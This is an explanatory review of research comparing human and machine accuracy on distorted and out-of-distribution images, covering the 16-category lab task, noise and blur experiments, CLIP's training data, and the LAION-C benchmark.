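# Comparing human and machine robustness to out-of-distribution images

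## What is compared when people and models name the same images

Research on human and machine robustness compares how well people and image-recognition models name objects in pictures that differ systematically from ordinary photographs. The pictures may be noisy, blurred, rotated, partly covered or taken in unusual settings, but the correct answer stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call them out-of-distribution (OOD) images because they fall outside the range of images from which a model learned. Vision scientists use the comparison to judge whether an artificial neural network is a plausible model of human sight. Engineers use human performance as a standard for how much damage to an image a recognition system should tolerate. In 2018 people were much more accurate than models on most kinds of OOD images. By the time of *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web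 data, the best models matched or outperformed people.

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the 16-category task. In the version that Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran for *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, an observer sits in a dark chamber, chin on a rest, 123 cm from a monitor. A small square appears for 300 ms to fix the gaze. Then a grainy gray photograph about 6 cm across, of a bird for example, appears for 200 ms, followed by a patch of noise for another 200 ms. The observer then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. If the observer clicks more than once, only the last click counts, and failing to click counts as an error. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

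To add grain, the experimenters reduced a grayscale photograph to 30% of its contrast, then added a random number between −*w* and *w* to each pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. They used eight values of *w*, from 0 (no noise) to 0.9. At 0.9, the noise turned 44% of the pixels pure black or pure white.

### How a model takes the same test

People click on one of the 16 answers, but researchers need a rule to turn a network's output into one of them. The rule depends on the kind of model.

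Most of the early networks were trained on ImageNet, a database of millions of labeled photographs. The standard version has 1,000 narrow categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog, and a network trained on it gives each category a probability. Most people could not name images using such narrow categories, so the 2018 team assigned ImageNet categories to the 16 everyday ones. They did this using WordNet, a database of word meanings that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They discarded the probabilities of unassigned categories, added up the rest within each everyday category, and took the category with the largest total as the network's answer.

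Adding up the probabilities favours categories that contain many ImageNet classes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a network, given a very blurred picture, spreads a probability of 0.30 over 100 dog breeds and puts 0.10 on the two classes that make up some other animal. Adding gives dog as the answer, while averaging gives the other animal, by 0.05 to 0.003. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, used the average. They argued that it gives the right probabilities if all 16 categories are equally likely to come up, which is how the experimenters compose the test. The 16 categories cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They decided against retraining the last layer of each network to give 16 outputs because the choices involved in training could themselves bias the result.

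The models being compared use one of two network designs. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. All three networks in the 2018 study were CNNs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. Researchers can train either design on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images or on far larger collections, so a difference between two models may come from the design, the data or both.

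CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match web images with their captions. The version in the 2021 study was trained on 400 million images. CLIP has no fixed list of categories, so its answers don't need to be converted from 1,000 categories to 16. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, gave such models the 16 category names directly, using the standard method of averaging over 80 phrasings of each name. The model turns the image and the text into lists of numbers and picks the category whose list is closest to the image's.

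Chat-type vision-language models (VLMs) combine a large language model with an image encoder, often taken from CLIP, and reply in words. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked them "Which option best describes the image?", gave them a lettered list of categories, and told them to reply with only the letter. Some models replied with the category name or a whole sentence instead. The researchers used simple rules to correct the replies they could and counted the rest as wrong.

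They also asked models for a short description and worked out the category from that. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, models named one of the two objects 78.9% of the time with the lettered list and 71.0% with the description. The second figure was lower largely because some descriptions were too generic to fit any category. Since the pictures were the same, the difference of about eight percentage points in measured accuracy came from the form of the question.

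### Why the picture is brief and masked

*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) defines core object recognition as the ability to tell an object from all others after less than 200 ms of viewing, without any hint of what will appear or where, and despite changes in the object's position, size, viewpoint or surroundings. The time limit is close to ordinary viewing, in which the eyes typically rest on one spot for 200 to 500 ms. Electrical recordings from the scalp show signs of recognition within 150 ms. This speed is a main reason for thinking that the brain recognizes objects largely in a single forward sweep of signals from the eye through the visual areas.

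Standard networks also process an image in a single forward pass. The brain has connections that run backward and sideways as well, and a person who looks for longer can use them, which vision scientists call recurrent processing. The noise pattern shown after the picture, known as a backward mask, is meant to cut this processing short. It can do so only as far as behavioral methods allow, because nobody can switch off feedback in a healthy observer.

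*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarizes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's argument that a fair comparison has to place human limits on machines, place machine limits on people, and fit the task to whoever performs it. Showing people a brief, masked picture places machine limits on them, and using the 16 categories fits the task to both people and machines.

Using a mask to limit people lowers their accuracy more on some pictures than on others. *The limits of feedforward vision* (2012) reports an experiment with partly covered and low-contrast objects in which masking impaired recognition most for the most degraded pictures. If that holds for noise and blur too, the mask lowers human scores most at the strongest distortions, where the comparison with machines is most interesting. Geirhos and colleagues also strengthened the mask partway through their 2018 experiments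 by multiplying its pixel values by four. They used the stronger mask for the blur and rotation tests and the weaker one for the noise and contrast tests.

No network setting corresponds to the 200 ms for which people see each image. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) point out that stimulus timing has no direct equivalent in an algorithm that keeps no state from one moment to the next, and they ask researchers to consider timing whenever they compare accuracy. A model that beats people on this task has beaten people with limited viewing time, and the 2021 team acknowledged that their observers might have scored higher with more.

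### Few observers, many trials

The noise experiment in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) had five participants. Each did 1,280 trials in 47 minutes, not counting breaks and practice. Five is a very small sample by the standards of medical trials or opinion polls.

The defense of testing so few people is that the precision of each person's curve depends on the number of trials, not the number of people. Each observer judged 160 pictures at each of eight noise levels. For someone who is right half the time, the standard error on 160 pictures is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160), or about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to trace how one person's accuracy falls as the noise grows. Smith and Little (2018) argue in *Small is beautiful* that each participant in such a design effectively replicates the whole experiment, and that vision science,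 which has long worked this way, shows no sign of the replication failures in social and cognitive psychology.

Crowdsourcing would bring in many more people, but the experimenter would lose control over how long each image actually stays on the screen, how the screen renders faint images, how far away viewers sit and whether they pay attention. These factors determine the result when an image is shown for 200 ms at 3% contrast.

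These studies use too few observers to measure well how much people differ from one another. The 2017 observers were all students at the University of Tübingen, and one of them was an author of the study. The 2021 study had 90 observers, but only four for each of its twelve graded distortions. "Human accuracy" in this literature mostly means the accuracy of a few practiced young adults with good eyesight.

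### Three questions

A set of answers from people and models can settle three separate questions.

To compare the accuracy of people and models, researchers take a simple average of each one's scores over a chosen set of conditions. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) left out undistorted images and every condition in which people scored below 20%, reasoning that comparing a model with people who are guessing teaches little. A different choice of conditions could change the size of the gap between people and models, and perhaps which is more accurate.

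When two observers start at different accuracies, a claim about who declines faster needs to state whether it measures the loss in percentage points or as a share of the starting score. In the 2017 noise experiment, the network VGG-16 fell from 89.9% correct without noise to 44.0% at *w* = 0.1, and an older network, AlexNet, fell from 70.0% to 19.3%. The losses are similar in percentage points (46 and 51), but VGG-16 kept about half of its starting accuracy and AlexNet little more than a quarter. People were still right about 75% of the time at that noise level, so the human advantage here doesn't depend on which measure is used.

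Two observers who each name 80 out of 100 pictures correctly may have missed the same 20 or entirely different ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore stress in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal processing. To find out whether people and models fail on the same images, researchers must show everyone the same pictures. The 2018 experimenters drew a fresh selection for each observer, so the 2021 team had to collect the human data again before they could calculate error consistency, a measure of how much two observers' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies predict.

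A model can come out ahead on the first two questions and still make mistakes that no person would make.

### Out of whose distribution?

For a network trained only on ImageNet, "out of distribution" has a fairly clear meaning, because the training set is a finite list of files that anyone can check. It consists of ordinary photographs, and pictures with heavy synthetic noise are not typical of it.

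"Out of distribution" becomes harder to define when the training set is a large part of the web, especially if the developer keeps it private. The 2021 team thought it unlikely that CLIP's training data included many of their stranger distortions, but likely that it included grayscale and low-contrast pictures. A grayscale test can therefore be out of distribution for some models but not others. *LAION-C* addresses this with new synthetic distortions that are probably absent from web training data.

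There is no list of the images a person has seen. An adult comes to the laboratory after decades of seeing rain, fog, dusk, dirty windows and bad photocopies. Geirhos and colleagues conceded in 2018 that evolution and experience had exposed their observers to some distortions, but maintained that nobody had met many of the exact manipulations they used. Their example of human generalization is that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognize objects at a carnival parade. That seems right, but confetti looks a good deal like snow, so how new a picture is to a person is a matter of judgment. People also gain experience during the session. An observer in the noise experiment saw 1,120 noisy pictures in under an hour, while the network's weights stayed fixed.

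Xu and colleagues propose to drop the training set from the definition and measure how far a distortion shifts human accuracy. They convert accuracies to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and compute

Δ = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures.

If people score 95% on clean pictures and 75% on blurred ones, the log-odds are 2.94 and 1.10. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure) gives a Δ of about −3.7. When applied to the 2021 data, this scale separated the conditions into four groups, the most extreme of which consisted of the conditions in which people were at chance.

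This scale makes levels of blur and noise comparable, which their raw settings were not, but it measures how hard a picture is for people to name. An unfamiliar picture that people name easily, such as the confetti scene, would score near zero and count as in distribution, while a familiar sight in very poor light would count as far out of distribution. The scale is useful for comparing people and models on equally hard pictures, but it can't show whether people generalize to things they have never seen.

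### Distortions, new photographs and new viewpoints

Researchers test robustness with images that differ from the training set in various ways. One way is to distort an image with an edit that has a known setting. To lower contrast to 10%, for example, experimenters multiply every pixel value by 0.1 and add 0.45, which leaves only grays between 0.45 and 0.55. Because experimenters can change the setting in steps, distortions are well suited to comparing how quickly accuracy falls in people and models.

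A natural distribution shift comes from differences in how people took or collected the photographs, such as the camera, the room or the framing. Nobody edits the pictures, so the test is closer to the conditions a deployed system faces. However, experimenters have no parameter they can adjust to control the shift. Two collections of photographs differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy from one to the other doesn't show which difference caused it.

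Changes of viewpoint fit neither description well. Turning a photograph by 90 degrees, as the 2018 experimenters did, is an edit that only moves pixels. Turning the object itself hides some surfaces and reveals others, so the experimenter needs a new photograph or a three-dimensional model. For example, a chair seen from directly above may show no legs.

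## Early laboratory tests with distorted images, 2017 to 2021

By 2016 the best networks made fewer mistakes on ImageNet photographs than people did. When an answer counted as wrong only if the correct category was missing from the top five guesses, people erred on 5.1% of the images and a leading network on 3.57%. Most of those photographs were of good quality. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, distorted photographs in five ways and found that blur and noise reduced the accuracy of four leading networks more than low contrast or two kinds of file compression did. They had no human scores for comparison, so the distorted photographs might have been unrecognizable to people too.

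A year later, Dodge and Karam (2017) collected the human scores in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. They recruited 15 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell apart ten breeds of dog. The participants studied 25 example photographs of each breed and could look at them again while answering. They had no time limit. The researchers set the strongest noise at a standard deviation of 200 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255) because people in a pilot test still did well at 100.

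On undistorted images, people averaged 92.9% accuracy, about level with the three networks. Under blur and noise, the networks fell far behind people. Fine-tuning, or further training, on blurred or noisy images of dogs closed only part of the gap. People's accuracy dropped more under blur than under noise, while the networks' dropped more under noise.

The procedure probably inflated human scores a little. Each picture first appeared at its strongest distortion, and a wrong answer brought it back later in a milder form. A correct answer also counted for all the milder levels. By the weakest level, someone guessing at random among ten breeds has had up to five tries and would score 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single try. The networks went through the same steps, but at high distortion the ones without fine-tuning put most pictures into one or two breeds, and repeating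 the same wrong answer does not raise the score.

Extra guesses can't explain the whole gap, though. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, repeated the procedure in a laboratory with eight observers, a 100 ms display and eight easy categories such as flamingo and llama. Fine-tuned networks came close to people at most distortion levels but fell clearly behind at the strongest ones, including the strongest of all, where everyone had made only one guess.

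### Twelve distortions

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues widened the comparison to twelve manipulations and 82,880 trials, using the 16-category task. They compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The size of people's lead over the networks depended heavily on the manipulation.

| Manipulation | What it does to the picture | Human lead |
|---|---|---|
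| Grayscale | Removes the color | Little or none |
| Opponent colors | Swaps each color for its opposite at the same brightness | Little or none |
| Low contrast | Squeezes all pixels toward mid-gray | Small |
| Power equalization | Gives every picture the same mix of coarse and fine detail | Small |
| Phase noise | Splits the picture into waves and shifts each by a random amount | Small |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random number to each pixel | Larger |
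| Low-pass filtering | Blurs | Larger |
| High-pass filtering | Removes coarse shading and leaves fine edges | Larger |
| Rotation | Turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Larger |
| Eidolons (three versions) | Displaces local structure, so that outlines look smeared or scrambled | Larger |

The 2017 preprint of this work, which tested the older networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, gives exact figures for some of these gaps. When Geirhos and colleagues raised the noise width from 0 to 0.1, people's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1% and GoogLeNet's from 81.7% to 34.0%. On medium-strength eidolons, people scored 75.3% and the three networks averaged 38.3%. The gap was smaller at low contrast, where VGG-16 was about as accurate as people. At 1% contrast, where people could only guess, VGG-16 still got 17.5% right.

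The eidolons matter for the argument about experience because the experimenters thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone had much prior exposure to them. But people may have had relevant practice, because the designers of eidolons meant them to evoke what everyone sees in the corner of the eye.

### Bottles everywhere

As the noise grew, the networks assigned most images to just a few of the 16 categories. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet classified 92% of images as bottles and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 62.5% as dogs. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 also classified nearly all images as bottles under strong noise, and mostly as dogs or birds under phase noise.

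The researchers measured this with the entropy of the answers, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers that go to each category. Entropy is 4 bits if an observer uses all 16 categories equally often and 0 if every answer is the same. People stayed near 4 bits even when they could hardly see anything, while AlexNet and GoogLeNet were close to 0 at a noise width of 0.6 or more.

The categories that the networks fell back on changed from one distortion to the next and didn't match the proportions in ImageNet, so the networks weren't making a reasonable guess based on which category was most common in training. The 2018 study also showed that the networks' probabilities weren't a reliable sign of the problem. Under uniform noise and eidolons, all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher distortion levels.

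Geirhos and colleagues made a ResNet-50 vary its answers by drawing them at random in proportion to its probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. At a noise width of 0.1, matching the human spread of answers this way pushed the network's accuracy below 10%, against 75% for people. So reducing its bias toward one category did not reveal much ability to recognize what was in the picture.

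In 2017 the Tübingen group guessed that networks struggle with noise because they treat it as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object, but the group did not test this. Later work suggests that the kind of noise matters. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that standard networks are unusually susceptible to white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, and less impaired by noise in which neighboring pixels vary together. The Tübingen group had used white noise, so the human advantage in its noise results is probably near its largest.

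### Training on the distortions

One objection to these comparisons is that the networks had not been trained on distorted images. Dodge and Karam raised it against the Tübingen preprint, arguing that people may have seen distorted pictures before, so testing networks without fine-tuning gave people an unfair advantage.

The 2018 study addressed the objection by training new networks from scratch. Each was a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, trained on images with a single type of manipulation at random strengths. These networks outperformed people by a large margin on the manipulation they had trained on. This showed that an ordinary convolutional network can recognize objects in heavy noise in a single forward pass if it has trained on noisy images, so feedback like the brain's isn't necessary for that.

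The specialists did badly elsewhere. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white, and to the eye it looks much like uniform noise. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at about chance on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true. (The experimenters never formally tested people on salt-and-pepper noise. They judged from informal comparisons that people would find it about as hard as the uniform kind.)

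Training a network on several distortions at once didn't make it robust to a new one. One network trained on eight distortions, including salt-and-pepper noise, reached high accuracy on all eight but scored poorly on uniform noise, which it hadn't seen. The same happened on salt-and-pepper noise with a network trained on uniform noise and seven other distortions. Both scored around 11 to 14% on the unseen noise, where chance is about 6% and a network trained on that noise alone scores above 70%.

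Engineers usually try to make fragile networks more robust through data augmentation, which means altering the training images to add variety. If training on one kind of image noise gives no protection against another, augmentation only works for distortions that somebody has anticipated. The number of possible distortions is unlimited, so a self-driving car will eventually encounter one that was not included in its training. The result also made it harder to attribute human robustness to exposure alone, since exposure had helped the networks so little with distortions other than the exact ones they were trained on.

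That conclusion turned out to be too strong, at least for engineering. The 2018 networks trained on noise of every strength used in the human test, including the heaviest. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues used much milder noise and tuned its strength. They started with a ResNet-50 that could already recognize clean images, and they left half of each training batch clean. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of common image corruptions such as noise, snow and JPEG compression, this method outperformed almost every earlier one for that network. It also improved performance on corruptions that the network hadn't trained on.

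Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used much higher noise levels. This may well explain why the two studies disagree, though the networks' starting points and the test images also differed. Rusak and colleagues also did not test people. Their result shows that augmentation can still make networks more robust, but not that training on mild noise gives a network human-level accuracy on heavily distorted images.

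### Fifty-two models against ninety people

By 2021 researchers had several new ways of building and training models, and Geirhos and colleagues tested which of them helped. They assembled 85,120 trials from 90 observers on 17 sets of pictures. Twelve sets repeated the 2018 manipulations. The other five, which had no strength setting, were sketches, outlines from an edge filter, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Human answers for the edges, silhouettes and shape-texture conflicts came from an earlier experiment.

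Of the 52 models, 24 were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet, and the rest differed in their training objective, design or amount of data. The accuracies below are equally weighted averages over the 17 sets. Geirhos and colleagues give the position of people in the ranking, from which the human average can be inferred to within a few percentage points.

| Model | Design | Training images | Average accuracy |
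|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L, larger dataset | Transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| People | | | between 70.8% and 73.3% |
| CLIP | Transformer | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | Transformer | 1.3 million | 70.6% |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | CNN | 940 million | 67.7% |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 | CNN | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | CNN | 1.3 million | 50.1% |
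| AlexNet | CNN | 1.3 million | 43.4% |

Only two of the 52 models beat people on average, one of them narrowly, but three years earlier people had been ahead on nearly everything.

**Self-supervision.** Self-supervised models learn without labels. The eight in this study learned, roughly, to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same photograph. Vision scientists had hoped that this would produce more humanlike models, since children don't learn from a million labeled pictures, but it made almost no difference to accuracy. Three versions of a method called SimCLR were unusually robust to uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, but SimCLR also alters its training pictures more heavily than usual, with random crops, color changes and blur. Ordinary supervised networks trained with the same alterations were just as robust, so the robustness came from the alterations.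 This result fits better with Rusak and colleagues' findings than with the pessimism of 2018, because the alterations improved robustness to noise even though they didn't include it.

**Adversarial training.** An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training includes such images in the training set. Among five ResNet-50 networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training, average accuracy across 17 sets of images barely changed at first and then fell, from 54.5% with none to 50.1% with the most. The worst loss was on the rotation set, where turning the picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

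A trade-off of this kind has some theoretical support. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analyzed a simple two-category task in which one pixel carries special information about the category. A model that relies on this pixel can withstand small changes to pixel values, but a shift or rotation can hide the pixel among the others. A model can avoid that by ignoring every position the pixel might move to, but then it loses the protection against small changes. They proved that the two kinds of robustness are nearly mutually exclusive for this task. The proof concerns small shifts and rotations of an artificial image, so it makes the loss at 90 degrees less surprising but doesn't really explain it.

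Researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with noise, blur and similar distortions. Some groups had reported gains on smaller image datasets, but Rusak and colleagues found severe losses on several corruptions when they tested an adversarially trained network on full ImageNet. The 2021 results support Rusak and colleagues' finding.

The largest vision transformer trained only on ImageNet reached 70.6%, compared with 62.1% for the best standard CNN. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that transformers were already better than standard CNNs trained on the same data. Their table supports this for the two larger transformers but not for the smallest, which scored 57.9%, below six of the standard CNNs. In their regression across all 52 models, transformers had no significant overall effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.86), although the effect of more data depended on the design. Only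 six of the 52 models were transformers, including CLIP, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate.

**More data.** Larger training sets brought the clearest gains, and their effect was significant in the regression (*p* < 0.001). Among the ResNet-50 models in the table, which share roughly the same basic design, going from 1.3 million to 14 million images is associated with a rise of 9.5 percentage points, and going from 14 million to 940 million with a further rise of only 2.3. These models also differ in training method, so the rises can't be attributed to the number of images alone. Models trained on more images didn't always rank higher, since Noisy Student beat models with three times its data. The researchers said they had mixed feelings about the gains from larger training sets because they had hoped for more from ideas taken from the study of the brain.

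The averages also obscure differences between the image sets. The more robust models exceeded human accuracy on twelve of the 17 sets, but people were still more robust on the other five, which contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape-texture conflicts and blurred pictures. On most of the twelve sets where models did better, they made errors on different images from people. In 2026, Xu and colleagues compared the same human data with a wider set of models and found that people still often did better under strong blur.

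### What the curves leave out

These experiments measured accuracy as distortion increased, so they show how much distortion people and networks can each tolerate at the same accuracy, which single scores can't show. In the 2017 data, people were right on about 46% of pictures at a noise width of 0.35. VGG-16 dropped to the same accuracy at 0.10, GoogLeNet at 0.08 and AlexNet at 0.06. People therefore tolerated about 3.5 to 6 times as much noise as the networks at that accuracy.

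But each human curve reflects only one viewing time. The dog-breed participants spent a median of six seconds on each undistorted picture, the Tübingen observers saw each picture for 200 ms, and the second Arizona group saw each for 100 ms. None of these studies varied the viewing time while keeping the pictures the same, so they can't show whether the models that outperformed people in 2021 would still do so if people had longer to look.

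The ranking also depends on which distortions the researchers picked. Three of the 17 sets are eidolons and two only change colors, while none contains fog or an object half hidden behind another. A different selection could move people up or down by several places, because four models and the human average fall between 69.8% and 73.3%. A model with a high average may not cope with other distortions, since some networks in 2018 could recognize objects through one kind of grain but not the other.

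## Whether web-scale training has closed the accuracy gap

CLIP and several other models that did well in the 2021 comparison were trained on hundreds of millions of images, and the web is full of blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. A model trained on thousands of blurred dogs may recognize another one without being able to handle damaged images in general. If so, the older distortion tests mostly measure familiarity with those distortions. The opposing view is that models learn something more general about objects from a large and varied training set, which helps them recognize pictures unlike any they were trained on. High scores on blur and noise are consistent with both views. To separate them, researchers have either removed images from the training set or invented distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web.

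### Removing the lookalikes, then the whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared test images with those in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train the open-source version of CLIP. They measured similarity by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produces for each image. CLIP was more accurate on test sketches that were more similar to images in the collection. It named 35% of the sketches correctly when the collection held nothing much like them, and up to 69% when it held a near copy.

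That correlation doesn't show that lookalikes improve accuracy, because a sketch with many lookalikes on the web may be a more typical drawing, and so easier to name. To test whether they do, the researchers found the ImageNet picture most similar to each test image, then removed every web image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. This left a web collection no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. A new CLIP model trained on it lost only a little accuracy, and the researchers concluded that lookalikes could not explain most of CLIP's robustness.

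A year later, an overlapping team found a flaw in this argument. Deleting images that closely resemble particular test sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images in one of the pruned collections were still "renditions", meaning drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. The retrained CLIP's training data therefore still included many images in this style, even without the near copies.

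This time the researchers filtered the training images by style. They labeled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only images classified with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on these photographs and on other datasets of the same size, and tested each version on photographs and renditions from test sets cleaned in the same way.

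| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When renditions such as drawings were removed from its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The loss was proportionally about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding photographs did not shrink it. CLIP still did fine on the photograph tests, which included pictures taken from odd angles and pictures chosen because they fool ImageNet networks, even though it had trained on no drawings except perhaps a few that the filtering classifier missed.

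The two results are compatible, since training on the general kind of image matters a great deal even though near copies of the test images matter little. But both studies concern style, and neither tested noise or blur. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other kinds of images to behave the same way but did not test this. Neither study tested people either, and because most adults have seen a great many drawings, a CLIP trained on drawings is more like a person in that respect than one that wasn't.

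### What makes CLIP robust

If training on web data were enough to close the accuracy gap, any reasonable network trained on it should do well. Geirhos and colleagues examined this in 2021 while trying to explain why CLIP scored so close to people on their benchmark.

The team doubted that the amount of data alone explained CLIP's results, because Noisy Student had a comparable amount and was more accurate than CLIP, but its errors resembled people's much less. They then considered whether CLIP had benefited from avoiding ImageNet's labels, about 6% of which are wrong. To test this, they had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained two ResNet-50 networks, one on CLIP's top label for each image and the other on its full set of probabilities. Neither was more robust than a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary labels.

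The last candidate was the training objective, matching images to captions. OpenAI had also trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the vision transformer, and it did very badly on the distorted images. The objective seems to help only in combination with the right design. Because the ResNet version had learned from the same web images, its poor result also counts against the view that web exposure explains everything. But this is only one pair of models, and the transformer may have had other advantages.

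### Six invented distortions

*LAION-C* takes the other route and changes the test instead of the training set. Its designers settled on six distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average color.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and pulls its color channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short colored strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and the like.
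- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, producing 131,040 test images. The task again has 16 categories, but most are new, including butterfly, snake, fruit and musical instrument.

The team checked in three ways whether these images are less familiar to web-trained models than those in the older ImageNet-C benchmark. They searched the LAION collection for ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found examples. They compared the models' accuracy on the two sets, and it was much lower on the new images. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images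 and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The three checks don't prove that the new distortions are absent from the web. The search showed only that the old ones are present, and photomosaics and glitch art certainly exist online. Low accuracy on a distortion could mean that it destroys more of the picture, rather than that it is unfamiliar. Feature distance is probably the best of the three checks, although a stronger distortion of any kind would tend to raise it too. Still, the argument holds as long as the new distortions are much rarer in the training data than blur or noise, which seems very likely.

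### People against models on LAION-C

The researchers tested 58 vision models and two chat-type VLMs from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory, who completed 11,400 trials in all. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, over twelve times as long as in the earlier Tübingen experiments, and the student then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six students judged each distortion.

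The table below gives the percentage correct, averaged over the five strengths. For each distortion, "Best vision model" is the most accurate of the 16 vision models for which the team published a full breakdown.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
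| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

The main figure in *LAION-C* plots the best person against the best model, and their scores are nearly equal on the first three distortions. But the best person is an odd standard, because it is a different person for different distortions. Each person also saw only 60 pictures at each strength, so the highest of the six people's scores is partly luck. The best model is also chosen from many and changes from one distortion to the next.

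Comparing a single model with the average person avoids both problems, and it favors the machines more. EVA-02, a large vision transformer, scored higher than the average person on all six distortions, averaging 66.8% against 47.0% for people. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini (50.2%) also beat the average person overall, though GPT-4o scored lower than people on two distortions and Gemini on three. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard choice when the first comparisons took place, scored only 19.9%, still far below people.

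The size of the lead is hard to interpret. Most of it comes from the last three distortions, two of which cover the object with shapes or stickers. These hide more than 60% of the object at the mildest setting and more than 90% at the strongest. The designers suspect that models get some of these images right by using the bits of background that remain visible. The EVA models were also trained partly to fill in hidden patches of images, which is useful practice for recognizing covered objects. And the designers deliberately included images that are hard for people, so a different set of six distortions could have produced a much smaller lead, or none.

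### How much of the picture is left

These low scores could mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to name the object. To test this, the team took a very large vision transformer pretrained on 2 billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 ImageNet images with the same distortions.

| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance Checkerboard | Geometric Shapes | Stickers |
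|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| After | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 |

The distorted images therefore still contain most of the information, and neither people nor ordinary models extract all of it. The fine-tuned model may well rely on cues that no person would use. A model that had already had a lot of practice with Vertical Lines would be unlikely to improve from 51% to 94% with fine-tuning, so this gain is arguably better evidence that the distortion was new to the model than any of the three official checks. The checkerboard distortion may have been more familiar, since the model started at 88% on it.

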